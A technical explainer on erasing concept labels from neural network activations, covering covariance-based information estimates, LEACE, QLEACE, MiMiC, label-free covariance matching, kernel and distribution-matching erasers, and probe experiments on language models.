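Choosing the directions where the class covariances differ most brings the bias back. In the 768-dimensional example, random matrix theory predicts that the largest sample variance ratio between the two identical classes will be about 2.9, although every true ratio is 1. The ten most extreme directions together give a J2 of about 0.64 nats, nearly the whole label entropy. An auditor who uses labels to select directions needs separate examples for the selection and the estimate.

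### Scoring on separate data

Scoring a Gaussian classifier on held-out examples avoids the upward bias, but sampling error then lowers the estimate. In the 768-dimensional example, errors in the two fitted covariances give the log-odds of a new activation a standard deviation of about 12, and the estimate is about −4 nats. This is correctly no evidence of label information, but the method would also miss a modest true difference between the covariances.

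### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels breaks any link between them and the activations but leaves the activations unchanged. Computing J2 for many shuffles therefore shows what values the estimate takes when the labels and activations are unrelated, without assuming Gaussian data. The average of these values is the baseline to subtract from the J2 computed with the real labels, and their spread shows how large the remainder must be to distinguish it from chance.

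Before shuffling labels, the auditor should centre each class on its own mean, for the reason given in the Ponde example. The shuffling must also account for dependence between examples. Words from one document resemble each other, so 12,000 words from 100 documents contain much less information about the covariance than 12,000 independent words, and the bias is larger than any formula based on n would give. If each document has a single label, the auditor should shuffle labels between documents. Ince and colleagues did the equivalent for a continuous brain recording by shuffling it in 10-second blocks.

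The shuffled baseline is exact only when the classes do not differ. If they do, shuffling mixes unlike classes in each group, which produces heavier tails and a somewhat different bias. Ince and colleagues distinguish between using an information estimate to measure the amount of information and using it to test for independence, where bias matters less. A shuffled baseline is fully reliable for the test but approximate for the amount.

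If the classes have too few samples for J2 to be finite, the tests in *Two sample tests for high-dimensional covariance matrices* still apply, since they allow d to be much larger than the sample sizes and do not assume Gaussian data. They check whether the covariances are equal but do not estimate the label information in nats.

### A procedure for one number

The following steps combine projection with a shuffled baseline.

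1. Split the data by document. Fit the eraser on one part and use the other only for the estimate. An eraser that equalizes the class covariances of its own sample would otherwise get J2 = 0 by construction.
2. Using the fitting part and no labels, choose the directions to keep among those that survive the edit. Pick d so that (K − 1)d(d+1)/(4n) is below 0.05 nats, where n is the number of examples in the estimation part, and the rarest class has at least ten examples per dimension. With two balanced classes and 12,000 examples, this allows 48 dimensions.
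3. Apply the edit and the projection to the estimation part, and centre each class on its own mean.
4. Compute the covariance term from Cholesky factors.
5. Shuffle the labels at least 200 times, between documents where necessary, and repeat step 4 each time. Subtract the average of the shuffled values from the value in step 4. The result is the number to report.
6. Calculate the p-value as one plus the number of shuffled values at least as large as the original, divided by one plus the number of shuffles.
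7. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on a random half of the documents. The uncorrected value should rise by about the size of the baseline, and the corrected value should stay the same within the spread of the shuffled values. If it does not, d is still too large for the sample.
8. Report the number together with d, the class sizes, the p-value and the label entropy. If the number exceeds H(Z), it is evidence that the covariances differ but cannot be an amount of information. For two balanced Gaussian classes, the floor ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−J2)) converts it to one that is always below ln 2.

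## How does quadratic erasure equalize class covariances when labels are known?

LEACE applies the same map to every activation. An eraser that knows each input's label can use a different map for each class, so it can make smaller edits and match covariances as well as means. However, a label-dependent edit can increase the label information in the activations.

### Moving each class to the overall mean

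Mean matching with known labels has the name Oracle LEACE. An appendix of *LEACE* gives the formula

x′ = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (z − E[Z]),

where z is the input's one-hot label and Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the label. The subtracted term is the best linear prediction of the centred activation from the label. For a one-hot label of class k, that prediction is μ_k − μ, so the edit is simply

x′ = x − μ_k + μ.

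EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, derives this by regressing each coordinate of X on Z separately and keeping the residual. A shorter argument gives the same answer. An edit that brings every class mean to some point m must move class k by m − μ_k on average, so its mean squared change within that class is at least ‖m − μ_k‖². The average of these lower bounds over the classes is smallest at m = μ, and the plain shift achieves that minimum.

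With two balanced classes, each class moves by half of δ, the difference between the class means. In the two-dimensional example, the edit subtracts 1 from coordinate one in class A and adds 1 in class B. Its mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for LEACE. Knowing the label does not reduce the change in the earlier case with X₂ = X₁ + Z, where both edits have a mean squared change of 1. There, X₂ − X₁ already gives the label, and LEACE uses it.

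Oracle LEACE removes no dimensions, so the determinants in J2 stay finite. It also leaves every class covariance unchanged, so J2 afterward equals the covariance term of the original activations, which is 0.255 nats in the example.

### One dimension

Quirke and Belrose derived QLEACE, which also equalizes the covariances. They find the smallest edit that gives a class a chosen mean and covariance, and they choose the mean and covariance that make the average edit smallest.

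One coordinate shows how both parts work. Suppose every class already has mean zero, class k has standard deviation σ_k, and the target standard deviation is τ. The mean squared change within class k is

E[(x − x′)²] = σ_k² + τ² − 2 Cov(x, x′).

The covariance of two variables is at most the product of their standard deviations, so the mean squared change to x in class k is at least (σ_k − τ)². Multiplying x by τ/σ_k reaches this minimum. The average of (σ_k − τ)² over the classes is smallest when τ is the average standard deviation, Σ_k p_k σ_k.

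After LEACE, the surviving coordinate of the example has standard deviations 1 and 3, so the target standard deviation is 2. QLEACE doubles every value in class A and multiplies every value in class B by two thirds. The mean squared change is 1² × 1 = 1 in class A and (1/3)² × 9 = 1 in class B, for an average of 1. Deleting the coordinate would give an average of 5. Using the pooled variance, 5, as the target instead of 4 would also equalize the class variances, but the average squared change would be slightly larger, at 1.056.

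Applying QLEACE to the original two coordinates adds the mean shift, which has its own cost of 1:

| Edit | Uses each input's label | Mean squared change | J2 afterward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle LEACE | yes | 1 | 0.255 |
| LEACE | no | 2 | 0.255 |
| QLEACE | yes | 2 | 0 |
| Deleting both coordinates | no | 7 | 0 (nothing remains) |

### Many dimensions

In several dimensions, the classes can be stretched along different axes, so averaging their standard deviations is no longer enough. The general solution comes from *optimal transport*, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least change. The squared *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest mean squared change that turns one into the other.

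Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2015), in *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space*, state the bound that replaces (σ_k − τ)². Moving class k to a distribution with mean m and covariance C has a mean squared change of at least

‖μ_k − m‖² + tr[Σ_k + C − 2(Σ_k^(1/2) C Σ_k^(1/2))^(1/2)].

The edit reaches this bound when it is the affine map x′ = m + T_k(x − μ_k), with

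T_k = Σ_k^(−1/2) (Σ_k^(1/2) C Σ_k^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_k^(−1/2).

Multiplying out T_k Σ_k T_k gives C, so the edited class has the right covariance. Many other matrices also produce this covariance, such as one that whitens the class, rotates it by any angle and then gives it covariance C. T_k is the only symmetric, positive definite choice, so it stretches or squeezes the class along perpendicular axes without rotating it. The bound holds for classes of any shape, so T_k gives the smallest edit that produces the required mean and covariance even when the classes are not Gaussian.

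The remaining step is to choose m and C. The best mean is again μ. The best C is the covariance of the *Wasserstein barycenter* of the Gaussians fitted to the classes, the distribution whose average squared Wasserstein distance to them is smallest. It is the only positive definite solution of

C = Σ_k p_k (C^(1/2) Σ_k C^(1/2))^(1/2).

Multiplying both sides by C^(−1/2) on the left and right gives the simpler condition that the inverse maps T_k⁻¹ average to the identity. The condition holds because each edited point y comes from one original point in each class, and the location with the smallest average squared distance to those points is their average. If that average were not y, moving y there would make the edit smaller. In the one-dimensional example, the inverse maps multiply by ½ and 3/2, which average to 1.

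In general the equation has no closed-form solution, but Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues solve it by repeating this argument. They start from a guess C₀, move every point of the target to the average of its originals, compute the new covariance and start again:

C_(t+1) = C_t^(−1/2) [Σ_k p_k (C_t^(1/2) Σ_k C_t^(1/2))^(1/2)]² C_t^(−1/2).

The sequence provably converges to the right covariance from any positive definite start, provided at least one class covariance is positive definite. If all the class covariances have the same principal axes, starting from the identity gives the exact answer in one step, and its standard deviation along each axis is the average of the classes' standard deviations. For randomly generated covariances, the method needed an average of 31.8 steps for two classes in 50 dimensions and 13.5 for 20 classes. An older iteration that omits the outer factors C_t^(−1/2)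 and the square needed 185.5 steps for the two classes. The tests stopped at 50 dimensions, so the number of steps needed for 768-dimensional activations is unknown.

To fit and apply QLEACE:

1. Estimate p_k, μ_k and Σ_k for every class from labelled activations.
2. Run the iteration until C stops changing.
3. Compute one matrix T_k per class.
4. Replace each activation x of class k with μ + T_k(x − μ_k).

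For 18 part-of-speech tags and 768 dimensions, the matrices T_k hold 10.6 million numbers, whereas Oracle LEACE needs only 18 mean vectors.

At the optimum, the mean squared change equals the total variance before the edit minus the total variance after it, tr Σ − tr C. The edit therefore always reduces the total variance unless the classes already have the same mean and covariance. In the two-dimensional example, the reduction is 7 − 5 = 2.

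### What equal covariances remove

After QLEACE, every class has mean μ and covariance C, so J2 is zero. If the classes were Gaussian before the edit, they stay Gaussian, because QLEACE applies an affine map to each class. A Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so the edited classes have the same distribution and the true label information is also zero. The same is true when the classes share any other elliptical shape, such as a multivariate Student t distribution with the same degrees of freedom in every class.

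For other shapes, a J2 of zero only confirms that the code ran correctly, just as a J1 of zero does after LEACE. For example, QLEACE has no effect on three-way parity, because both classes already have mean zero and identity covariance. Every T_k is therefore the identity, and the activation still determines the label.

The formula for T_k also requires every class to have an invertible covariance, which the XOR pattern violates. Each XOR class lies on a diagonal line, and an affine map can only send a line to another line or to a point, so it cannot spread the class over the plane to match the target covariance. Quirke and Belrose similarly note that an edit without randomness cannot turn a single point into a Gaussian. Invertibility also fails when a class has too few examples for J2 to be finite. With slightly more examples, T_k enormously stretches the data along directions where the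 sample variance is close to zero.

### How the edit can add label information

By the data processing inequality, I(X′;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Z) if X′ is a function of X alone. LEACE meets this condition because, once fitted, it applies the same function to every activation. The maps in Oracle LEACE and QLEACE depend on Z as well as X, so the inequality does not apply to them, and I(X′;Z) is limited only by the label entropy.

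The binary coordinate from the first section shows how far label information can rise. It agrees with a balanced label 90% of the time, so it carries 0.368 nats. The class means are 0.9 and 0.1, and Oracle LEACE moves both to 0.5:

| Original value | After the edit, class A | After the edit, class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The four edited values are all different, so anyone who sees one knows the label. The label information rises from 0.368 nats to the maximum, 0.693. J2 is zero because both classes have mean 0.5 and variance 0.09.

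The scaling in QLEACE has the same effect on integer-valued data, such as counts. Suppose the probability of the integer n is proportional to exp(−n²/2) in class A and to exp(−n²/18) in class B. These are integer versions of the two Gaussians in the running example. Their variances are 1 and 9 to six decimal places, and the label information is 0.186 nats. QLEACE multiplies the values in class A by 2 and those in class B by 2/3, which puts class A on the even integers and class B on the multiples of 2/3.

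After the edit, two thirds of class B's activations fall between the even integers, where class A never appears. On the even integers, class A is three times as likely as class B. The label information therefore rises by 70%, to 0.318 nats, and the accuracy of the best classifier rises from 74.9% to 83.3%, even though J2 falls from 0.255 to 0.

The grids overlap this much only because 3 is a multiple of 1. If class B had a standard deviation of 3.1, the grids would coincide at 0 and at almost no other point with non-negligible probability, and the edited data would contain 0.547 nats of label information.

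The polynomial version of the LEACE theorem implies that no quadratic predictor can use this information, but a neural network can learn the spacing. Adding random noise from the same distribution to all edited activations would hide the grids without using the label, but the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1, half that of the edited data.

Quirke and Belrose describe a version for images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1 (or 0 and 255), so an image with d of them is a point in a d-dimensional cube. Each class's affine map turns the cube into a different slanted box, a parallelepiped, and an expressive network may learn which box an image belongs to. Suppose a single pixel has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1 in one class, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3 in the other. The target mean is 0.4 and the target standard deviation 0.2. The first class's map sends the interval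 [0, 1] to [−0.2, 1.8], and the second class's map sends it to [0.07, 0.73], so any edited value above 0.73 must come from the first class.

Sampling error can add label information even to Gaussian data. Suppose two classes have the same 768-dimensional Gaussian distribution, so the activations carry no label information, and we fit QLEACE to 6,000 examples of each class. The two sample covariances differ by chance, so QLEACE applies a different map to each class and gives the classes different covariances on new labelled inputs. To leading order, J2 computed from the exact covariances of the edited classes is d(d+1)/(4n) = 12.3 nats. This equals the sampling bias in the previous section, but here it reflects a real difference between the edited classes. By the floor formula for Gaussian classes, the edited activations carry practically all of the 0.693 nats of label entropy. On the 12,000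 examples used for fitting, J2 is exactly zero. Oracle LEACE has the same problem on a much smaller scale, about 0.03 nats, because it estimates only the means.

EleutherAI warns against training deep networks on Oracle LEACE's output for this reason. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on such data often predicted the label better than networks trained on the original data. Quirke and Belrose call this effect *backfiring* and also found it with QLEACE. EleutherAI suspects that the label-dependent edit is most useful inside a frozen, pretrained model, which cannot adapt to the traces the edit leaves. That use is plausible for measuring how a model uses a concept, but the edit does not protect the label from someone who trains a new nonlinear probe on the edited activations.

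### Matching one class to another

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same transport map to *steer* a language model, that is, to change its behaviour by editing its activations. The method, called MiMiC, leaves a target class unchanged and maps a source class to the target's mean and covariance. It replaces each source activation x with μ_target + T(x − μ_source), where T is the matrix given above with the target class's covariance in place of C.

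Steering moves activations in a definite direction, here from the toxic distribution to the non-toxic one, while erasure only removes the difference between them. Singh and colleagues argue that erasure alone may leave the model unable to tell toxic from non-toxic text and could even make it produce more toxic text.

Used as an eraser, MiMiC equalizes the class means and covariances but changes the data more than QLEACE does. In the one-dimensional example, mapping class A to class B multiplies class A by 3, for a mean squared change of 4 in class A and 0 in class B, or 2 on average. The average for QLEACE is 1. For any two balanced classes, mapping one to the other makes exactly twice the mean squared change of mapping both to their barycenter.

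Singh and colleagues derive the correct map from the two moment constraints and a least-squares objective, but wrongly remark that the constraints alone determine it. In one dimension, both 3x and −3x turn a variance of 1 into 9, and only the least-squares objective selects 3x. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, describe the map as minimizing the Wasserstein distance under Gaussian assumptions. Those assumptions are needed for the edited class to match the target's whole distribution, but the map is the smallest edit that matches the mean and covariance even without them.

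Matching both moments also prevents activations from clustering by label on average. Singh and colleagues prove that, after the edit, the expected squared distance between two activations is the same whether they share a class or not. They point out that this holds only on average, so an activation's nearest neighbours can still share its label. In the surviving coordinate after LEACE, the expected squared distance is 2 within class A, 18 within class B and 10 between them. QLEACE makes all three 8, and mapping class A to class B makes all three 18.

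MiMiC needs to know whether each input belongs to the source class. When it does not, Singh and colleagues use one of two substitutes:

- For gender in biographies, they trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict the class from the activation. It was right for 96.8% of the development set, and they edited only the activations that it assigned to the source class.
- For toxicity during text generation, they edited an activation if it was closer to the toxic class mean than to the non-toxic one. This worked better than a classifier.

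If the label is predicted from the activation X alone instead of being known, the whole edit is a function of X, so by the data processing inequality it cannot increase the label information. However, the moments of the edited activations no longer match exactly across classes, because the edit treats some inputs as members of the wrong class.

In the variance example, the best classifier is right only 74.2% of the time. Using its predictions in place of the true labels in QLEACE gives the classes variances of 2.29 and 5.13, instead of 4 for both. By numerical integration, the label information falls from 0.186 to about 0.085 nats, while J2 is 0.040 nats. This substitution works well only when the classes are easy to tell apart from the activation, since that is when accurate predictions are easiest to obtain.

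Singh and colleagues also tried applying the map to every activation, regardless of class. On GPT-2 large, this reduced toxicity more than editing only the activations near the toxic mean. But it raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts each next word, from 22.6 to 54.0. The selective edit raised it to 24.2. The unselective version would not work as an eraser, because applying the same invertible map to both classes leaves J2 and the true label information unchanged.

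## Can covariance differences be removed without knowing the labels?

An eraser that uses labels only for fitting, as LEACE does, applies the same function to every activation, so it can never add label information. LEACE matches the class means by deleting at most K − 1 dimensions, but matching the covariances requires deleting far more.

### How many dimensions can survive

An affine map x ↦ Tx + b turns a class covariance Σ_k into TΣ_kTᵀ. For two classes with covariance difference D = Σ_A − Σ_B, the edited covariances are equal exactly when TDTᵀ = 0. If T is invertible, this implies D = 0, so T must flatten some directions to equalize covariances that differ. Adding random noise does not change this, because it adds the same matrix to every class covariance.

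Suppose r dimensions survive. Each surviving number is a score vᵀx, and the vectors v form an r-dimensional space V. The covariances agree when vᵀDw = 0 for every v and w in V. If D has p positive, q negative and z zero eigenvalues, then r is at most min(p, q) + z:

1. If v is a nonzero combination of the p eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, vᵀDv is positive. V therefore contains no such combination.
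2. Two subspaces of a d-dimensional space that share only the zero vector have dimensions that add up to at most d. Hence r ≤ d − p = q + z.
3. The same argument with the negative eigenvalues gives r ≤ p + z.

Pairing eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have opposite signs reaches this limit. Let u and w be unit eigenvectors with eigenvalues a and −b, where a and b are positive. Then v = √b u + √a w satisfies vᵀDv = ba − ab = 0. There are min(p, q) disjoint pairs of this kind, and vᵢᵀDvⱼ = 0 for combinations from different pairs. The z eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero can also be kept. If z = 0, at most half the dimensions survive.

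Suppose two equally likely classes, A and B, have the same mean, with covariances diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4). The covariance difference D is diag(3, −3), so one dimension can be kept, the diagonal score (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which has variance 2.5 in both classes. Keeping only this score lowers J2 from 0.223 nats to 0. The other diagonal score, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, also has variance 2.5 in both classes, but keeping both brings the difference back, because their covariance is 1.5 in class A and −1.5 in class B. Removing the difference by deleting eigenvectors of D would leave nothing, because the eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes and both have nonzero eigenvalues.

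If one class has the larger variance in every direction, there are no pairs to form, and an exact affine eraser without labels has to delete everything. In the running example, it has to delete the coordinate that remains after LEACE, where the class variances are 1 and 9. It would also have to delete an entire BERT activation if class B were only 10% more variable than class A in all 768 directions.

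For a two-class label in BERT, LEACE deletes one dimension and leaves 767. Deleting enough dimensions to match the covariances as well leaves at most 383, unless some eigenvalues of the remaining covariance difference are exactly zero.

With more classes, equalizing the covariances generally means losing more dimensions. An r-dimensional subspace of d dimensions has r(d − r) free parameters, and equalizing K covariances on it imposes (K − 1)r(r + 1)/2 equations. Unless the covariances have special structure, a solution needs at least as many free parameters as equations. For 18 part-of-speech tags and the 751 dimensions that LEACE leaves, this limits r to at most 78.

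These limits apply to exact equality. In a finite sample every eigenvalue of D is nonzero, even when the true covariances are identical, so exact equality would require deleting half of the activation's dimensions because of sampling error. The published label-free methods delete a few directions and accept an approximate match.

### ALF-QLEACE and CovMatch

Quirke and Belrose propose ALF-QLEACE, short for approximate label-free QLEACE. It works as follows:

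1. Apply LEACE.
2. For each class, compute the departure D_k = Σ_k − Σ̄, where Σ̄ is the average of the class covariances.
3. Find the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value among all the D_k, and take its unit eigenvector u.
4. Replace every activation x with x − u(uᵀx), and update the covariances to match.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as many times as desired.

A deletion cannot increase the largest departure of any class, so repeating the steps never makes the match worse by this measure.

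Each step is the best possible deletion of a single direction if all the eigenvalues of the departure have the same sign. Quirke and Belrose argue for this without the condition on signs, but the diagonal example is a counterexample. The departure of class A there is diag(1.5, −1.5). Deleting either eigenvector leaves a departure of 1.5, while deleting (x₁ − x₂)/√2 leaves none. Their argument relies on the best low-rank approximation of a matrix, which is a different problem from choosing a projection that acts on both sides of it.

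CovMatch, which Avitan and colleagues use to prepare activations for their nonlinear eraser, is for labels with two classes:

1. Fit LEACE on the training activations and apply it to all of them.
2. Compute the difference between the two class covariances.
3. Take the two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute values.
4. Add the direction of any remaining difference between the class means, and make the three vectors orthonormal with a QR decomposition.
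5. Subtract from each activation its component along these three vectors.

After LEACE the mean difference is practically zero, so Avitan and colleagues count only two deleted dimensions. A QR decomposition can return a unit vector even for a column that contains only rounding error, so code that does not check for this may delete a third, arbitrary direction. This does little harm in activations with hundreds of dimensions.

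With two classes, each departure D_k is a multiple of the covariance difference. ALF-QLEACE and CovMatch therefore pick the same directions in the same order and differ mainly in when they stop.

Avitan and colleagues delete only two eigenvectors in all 119 of their test settings. They reason that the class variances of a binary concept differ along two axes, and that later eigenvectors describe noise. A binary label limits the difference between the means to one direction, but the covariances can differ along many. If ten independent coordinates each have variance 1 in one class and 9 in the other, deleting two leaves a J2 of 2.04 nats, so the activation still carries at least 0.57 nats of label information, compared with 0.664 originally.

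Their empirical reason is better. Deleting three or more directions did not reduce leakage further, and it began to lower accuracy on the concepts they wanted to preserve. This could mean that two directions held all the covariance information that mattered, or that the ranking chose poor directions from the third onward.

### Difference or ratio

Both algorithms rank directions by the difference between the class variances, but the covariance term depends on their ratio. Suppose two equally likely Gaussian classes have variances 100 and 110 in one direction, and 1 and 4 in another. The differences are 10 and 3, so both algorithms delete the first direction. However, the covariance term is larger for the second direction, at about 0.11 nats compared with 0.0006 for the first.

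| Ranking rule | Class variances in the deleted direction | Mean squared change | J2 left (nats) | Best accuracy using the remaining direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 100 and 110 | 105 | 0.112 | 66.1% |
| Largest ratio | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 0.0006 | 51.2% |

Ranking by difference makes an edit 42 times larger and leaves nearly 200 times as much covariance information. The ranking also depends on units, because multiplying a coordinate by 10 multiplies its variance difference by 100 without changing the label information.

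Whitening the activations first fixes this. For two equally likely classes:

1. Apply LEACE and restrict everything to the directions that survive.
2. Whiten with the pooled covariance Σ_W, so that the average class variance is 1 in every direction.
3. Find the eigenvectors of class A's whitened covariance. If an eigenvalue is m, class B has variance 2 − m in the same direction, and the direction contributes −¼ ln[m(2 − m)] to the covariance term.
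4. Delete the directions in which m is furthest from 1.
5. Undo the whitening, as LEACE does.

The variances 1 and 4 give m = 0.4, and 100 and 110 give m = 0.952. Undoing the whitening at the end also makes the edit as small as possible for the scores it deletes. For more than two classes, the matrix Σ_k p_k M_k² replaces class A's covariance, where M_k is the relative deviation of class k from the total covariance. The directions to delete are the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. SAVE, a dimension-reduction method from 1991, does the same computation when the class means are equal. It weights classes by frequency, unlike ALF-QLEACE, which can pick a direction because of one rare class with a badly estimated covariance.

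Pairing directions can halve the number of deletions. If one whitened direction u has m = 1 + a and another, w, has m = 1 − b, then the combination √b u + √a w, scaled to unit length, has variance 1 in both classes. Deleting only the perpendicular combination removes the contributions of both directions. In the example with covariances diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4), one such deletion brings J2 to zero, while deleting one eigenvector leaves 0.112 nats. Neither ALF-QLEACE nor CovMatch pairs directions this way.

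Ranking by ratio is more sensitive to sampling error, which is the best argument for ranking by difference. In the earlier 768-dimensional example, sampling error alone gave a largest variance ratio of about 2.9, so a spurious direction there would rank above one with a true ratio of 2. Avitan and colleagues fit on 7,200 examples, and their largest language model has 5,376 dimensions. If the classes are balanced, each has 3,600 examples, fewer than the number of dimensions, so each class has no sample variance in some directions where the other class varies, and the ratio there is infinite. The usual compromise is to keep as many principal components as the sample supports, rank them by ratio on half the data, and check the ratios on the other half.

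### Squared and product features

The limit on dimensions applies only to affine maps. For the coordinate with variances 1 and 9, replacing x with 1.596 times its sign makes the activation independent of the label, because both classes are symmetric about zero. The mean squared change is 2.45, compared with 5 for deleting the coordinate. A nonlinear eraser that doesn't use the label can therefore preserve some of the information in a coordinate that an affine eraser would have to delete.

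One way to look for such erasers is to apply a linear method to a longer vector containing the coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products. Matching the class means of this vector also matches the class covariances of the original coordinates.

It is difficult to turn the edited feature vector back into an activation. In the one-coordinate example, the longer vector is (x, x²), and the class means of its second entry are 1 and 9. LEACE replaces that entry with its overall average, so the output is (x, 5), which corresponds to an activation only if x is √5 or −√5. Passing the first entry back to the network would return x unchanged, with all its label information. The XOR pattern has the same problem, since the edit sets the product x₁x₂ to 0 while both coordinates stay at 1 or −1. Finding an activation that fits an edited feature vector is called the *pre-image problem*.

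Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried this with several feature spaces in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. They used *kernels*, functions that compute the inner product of two feature vectors without writing the vectors out. For example, the features of the degree-2 polynomial kernel (γxᵀy + α)² include all squares and pairwise products of the activation's coordinates. They trained a projection that deletes one direction of the feature space against a classifier that predicts the label from the rest, rather than matching means. They then trained a neural network to output an ordinary activation whose features resemble the projected ones. This solves the pre-image problem only approximately.

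They tested erasing gender from GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. Before erasure, every kernel classifier was over 99% accurate. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings averaged 59%. A polynomial classifier with different settings was still 98% accurate, and a small neural network was 97% accurate whichever kernel the eraser used.

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that changing a kernel's settings changes its features, but this does not fully explain it. All degree-2 polynomial kernels with positive γ and α describe the same quadratic functions, so exactly matching the class means and covariances would have protected against all of them. Deleting only one direction and using an approximate pre-image probably contributed to the failure, along with any classifiers of higher degree.

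Later kernel methods have not solved this problem. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator, a kernel-based eraser from 2025, may return a vector with a different number of dimensions from the original. A probe can take such a vector as input, but the network's next layer cannot.

Quirke and Belrose avoid the pre-image problem by editing images directly. A gradient-based optimizer adjusts the pixels of the original images until the class means and covariances nearly match, with a penalty for large changes. A sigmoid function keeps every pixel in its valid range, so each output is a real image. However, the optimization uses the labels and produces no map that could edit a new image.

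### Matching whole distributions

Some erasers are designed to match the classes' entire distributions, not just their means and covariances. LEOPARD, by Saillenfest and Lemberger, is an orthogonal projection onto a chosen number of dimensions, applied without labels. They train it to minimize the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between distributions that, with a Gaussian kernel, is zero only when the distributions are identical. Identical distributions have equal covariances, so a perfect match is subject to the same dimension limit. On BERT encodings of biographies, they ran LEACE first and then kept 150 of the 768 dimensions. A neural-network probe's accuracy on gender fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the majority class, but accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that strong erasure often requires deleting a large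 subspace.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) shows that a nonlinear map can avoid that loss. It gives each class its own invertible map to one shared distribution, approximately a standard Gaussian. Each map alternates rotations shared by all classes with adjustments that make each coordinate Gaussian within the class. Fitting uses true labels, but a new activation goes through the map for its predicted class, so the edit depends only on the activation. Wrong predictions send some activations through the wrong map, which prevents an exact match, and Saillenfest derives the resulting penalty. On the same biographies, profession accuracy after the edit was 70.2%. Like QLEACE with predicted labels, the method is most reliable for labels that a classifier can already predict almost perfectly.

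## What have experiments found about label information in the covariances?

Theory cannot determine how much label information CovMatch and ALF-QLEACE remove when they delete a few directions, so two groups ran experiments. Avitan and colleagues edited the activations of already trained language models and trained probes on the edited activations. Quirke and Belrose edited images and trained new classifiers on them.

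### CovMatch on 13 language models

Avitan and colleagues took activations from the middle layer of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. They erased three two-class labels, one at a time, and chose for each an attribute that the edit should preserve:

- sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while preserving the answer preference;
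- the gender of the person in a biography, while preserving the profession;
- whether a response is safe, while preserving which of two responses is more helpful.

For each of the 39 combinations of model and label, they drew 12,000 examples. They fitted the erasers on 7,200, used 2,400 to decide when to stop training the probes, and scored the probes on the other 2,400. After each edit they trained a new probe, a small neural network with 128 hidden units, for at most 200 steps. The table gives its average accuracy over the 13 models. The last column gives the results for the iterative nonlinear eraser that the paper introduces.

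| Label | Always guessing the commonest class | After LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch | After the nonlinear eraser as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

Across all 39 combinations, mean leakage was 18.6 pp after LEACE and 8.9 pp after CovMatch. These averages use the loosest of the paper's damage limits, which lets an edit lower accuracy on the attribute to preserve by up to 10 pp. Both erasers met this limit in every combination. CovMatch deletes two directions, out of 896 in the smallest model and 5,376 in the largest. Those two directions therefore accounted for about half of the leakage that the probe could find after the class means were matched.

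The results behind these averages differ greatly between labels and between models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, CovMatch lowered the probe's accuracy on safety from 75.2% to 52.9%, close to the 51.0% from always guessing the most common class. On gender, it lowered accuracy only from 70.9% to 68.4%, compared with 53.9% from guessing the most common class. With 2,400 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 1 pp, so the 2.5 pp drop for gender is only about twice the standard error of the difference.

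The next table gives the leakage in pp for seven of the models, first after LEACE and then after LEACE and CovMatch.

| Model | Sycophancy | Gender | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0 → 0.0 | 17.0 → 14.5 | 24.2 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 → 0.0 | 28.3 → 24.9 | 24.9 → 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.2 → 0.0 | 9.9 → 2.3 | 11.3 → 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 17.6 → 0.0 | 16.9 → 7.4 | 21.6 → 21.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.7 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 6.7 | 7.9 → 0.0 |
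| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.5 → 0.0 | 35.0 → 25.5 | 32.7 → 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 → 0.0 | 31.2 → 27.6 | 31.5 → 30.1 |

After CovMatch, the probe's accuracy was within half a percentage point (pp) of the majority rate in 16 of the 39 combinations, 12 for sycophancy, four for safety and none for gender. For safety, leakage fell below 2 pp in six models and stayed above 20 pp in four (Gemma-3-1B, both Llama models and Mistral-7B). The texts and labels were the same for every model, so the difference comes from how each model represents safety.

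LEACE, which matches the class means, hid sycophancy completely from the probe only in the three Qwen models and Gemma-3-4B. Sycophancy still leaked in the other nine of the 13 models. INLP, which deletes many more directions, left a leakage of 0.3 pp in Mistral-7B. Avitan and colleagues describe sycophancy as a label that linear erasers already remove, which is true of INLP but not of LEACE.

### When a probe at the majority rate misses the label

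In Mistral-7B, the accuracy of a sycophancy probe was 92.0% after LEACE and fell to the majority rate of 55.1% once CovMatch deleted two more directions. Another result in the same paper contradicts the simplest explanation, that those two directions held all the remaining label information.

Avitan and colleagues also ran the nonlinear eraser without keeping its edits near natural activations, to test whether that restriction helps. This version started from the same LEACE and CovMatch steps. In Mistral-7B, it left 36.9 pp of sycophancy leakage, the same as LEACE alone. In Gemma-3-12B, it left 7.7 pp, compared with 0.0 after CovMatch.

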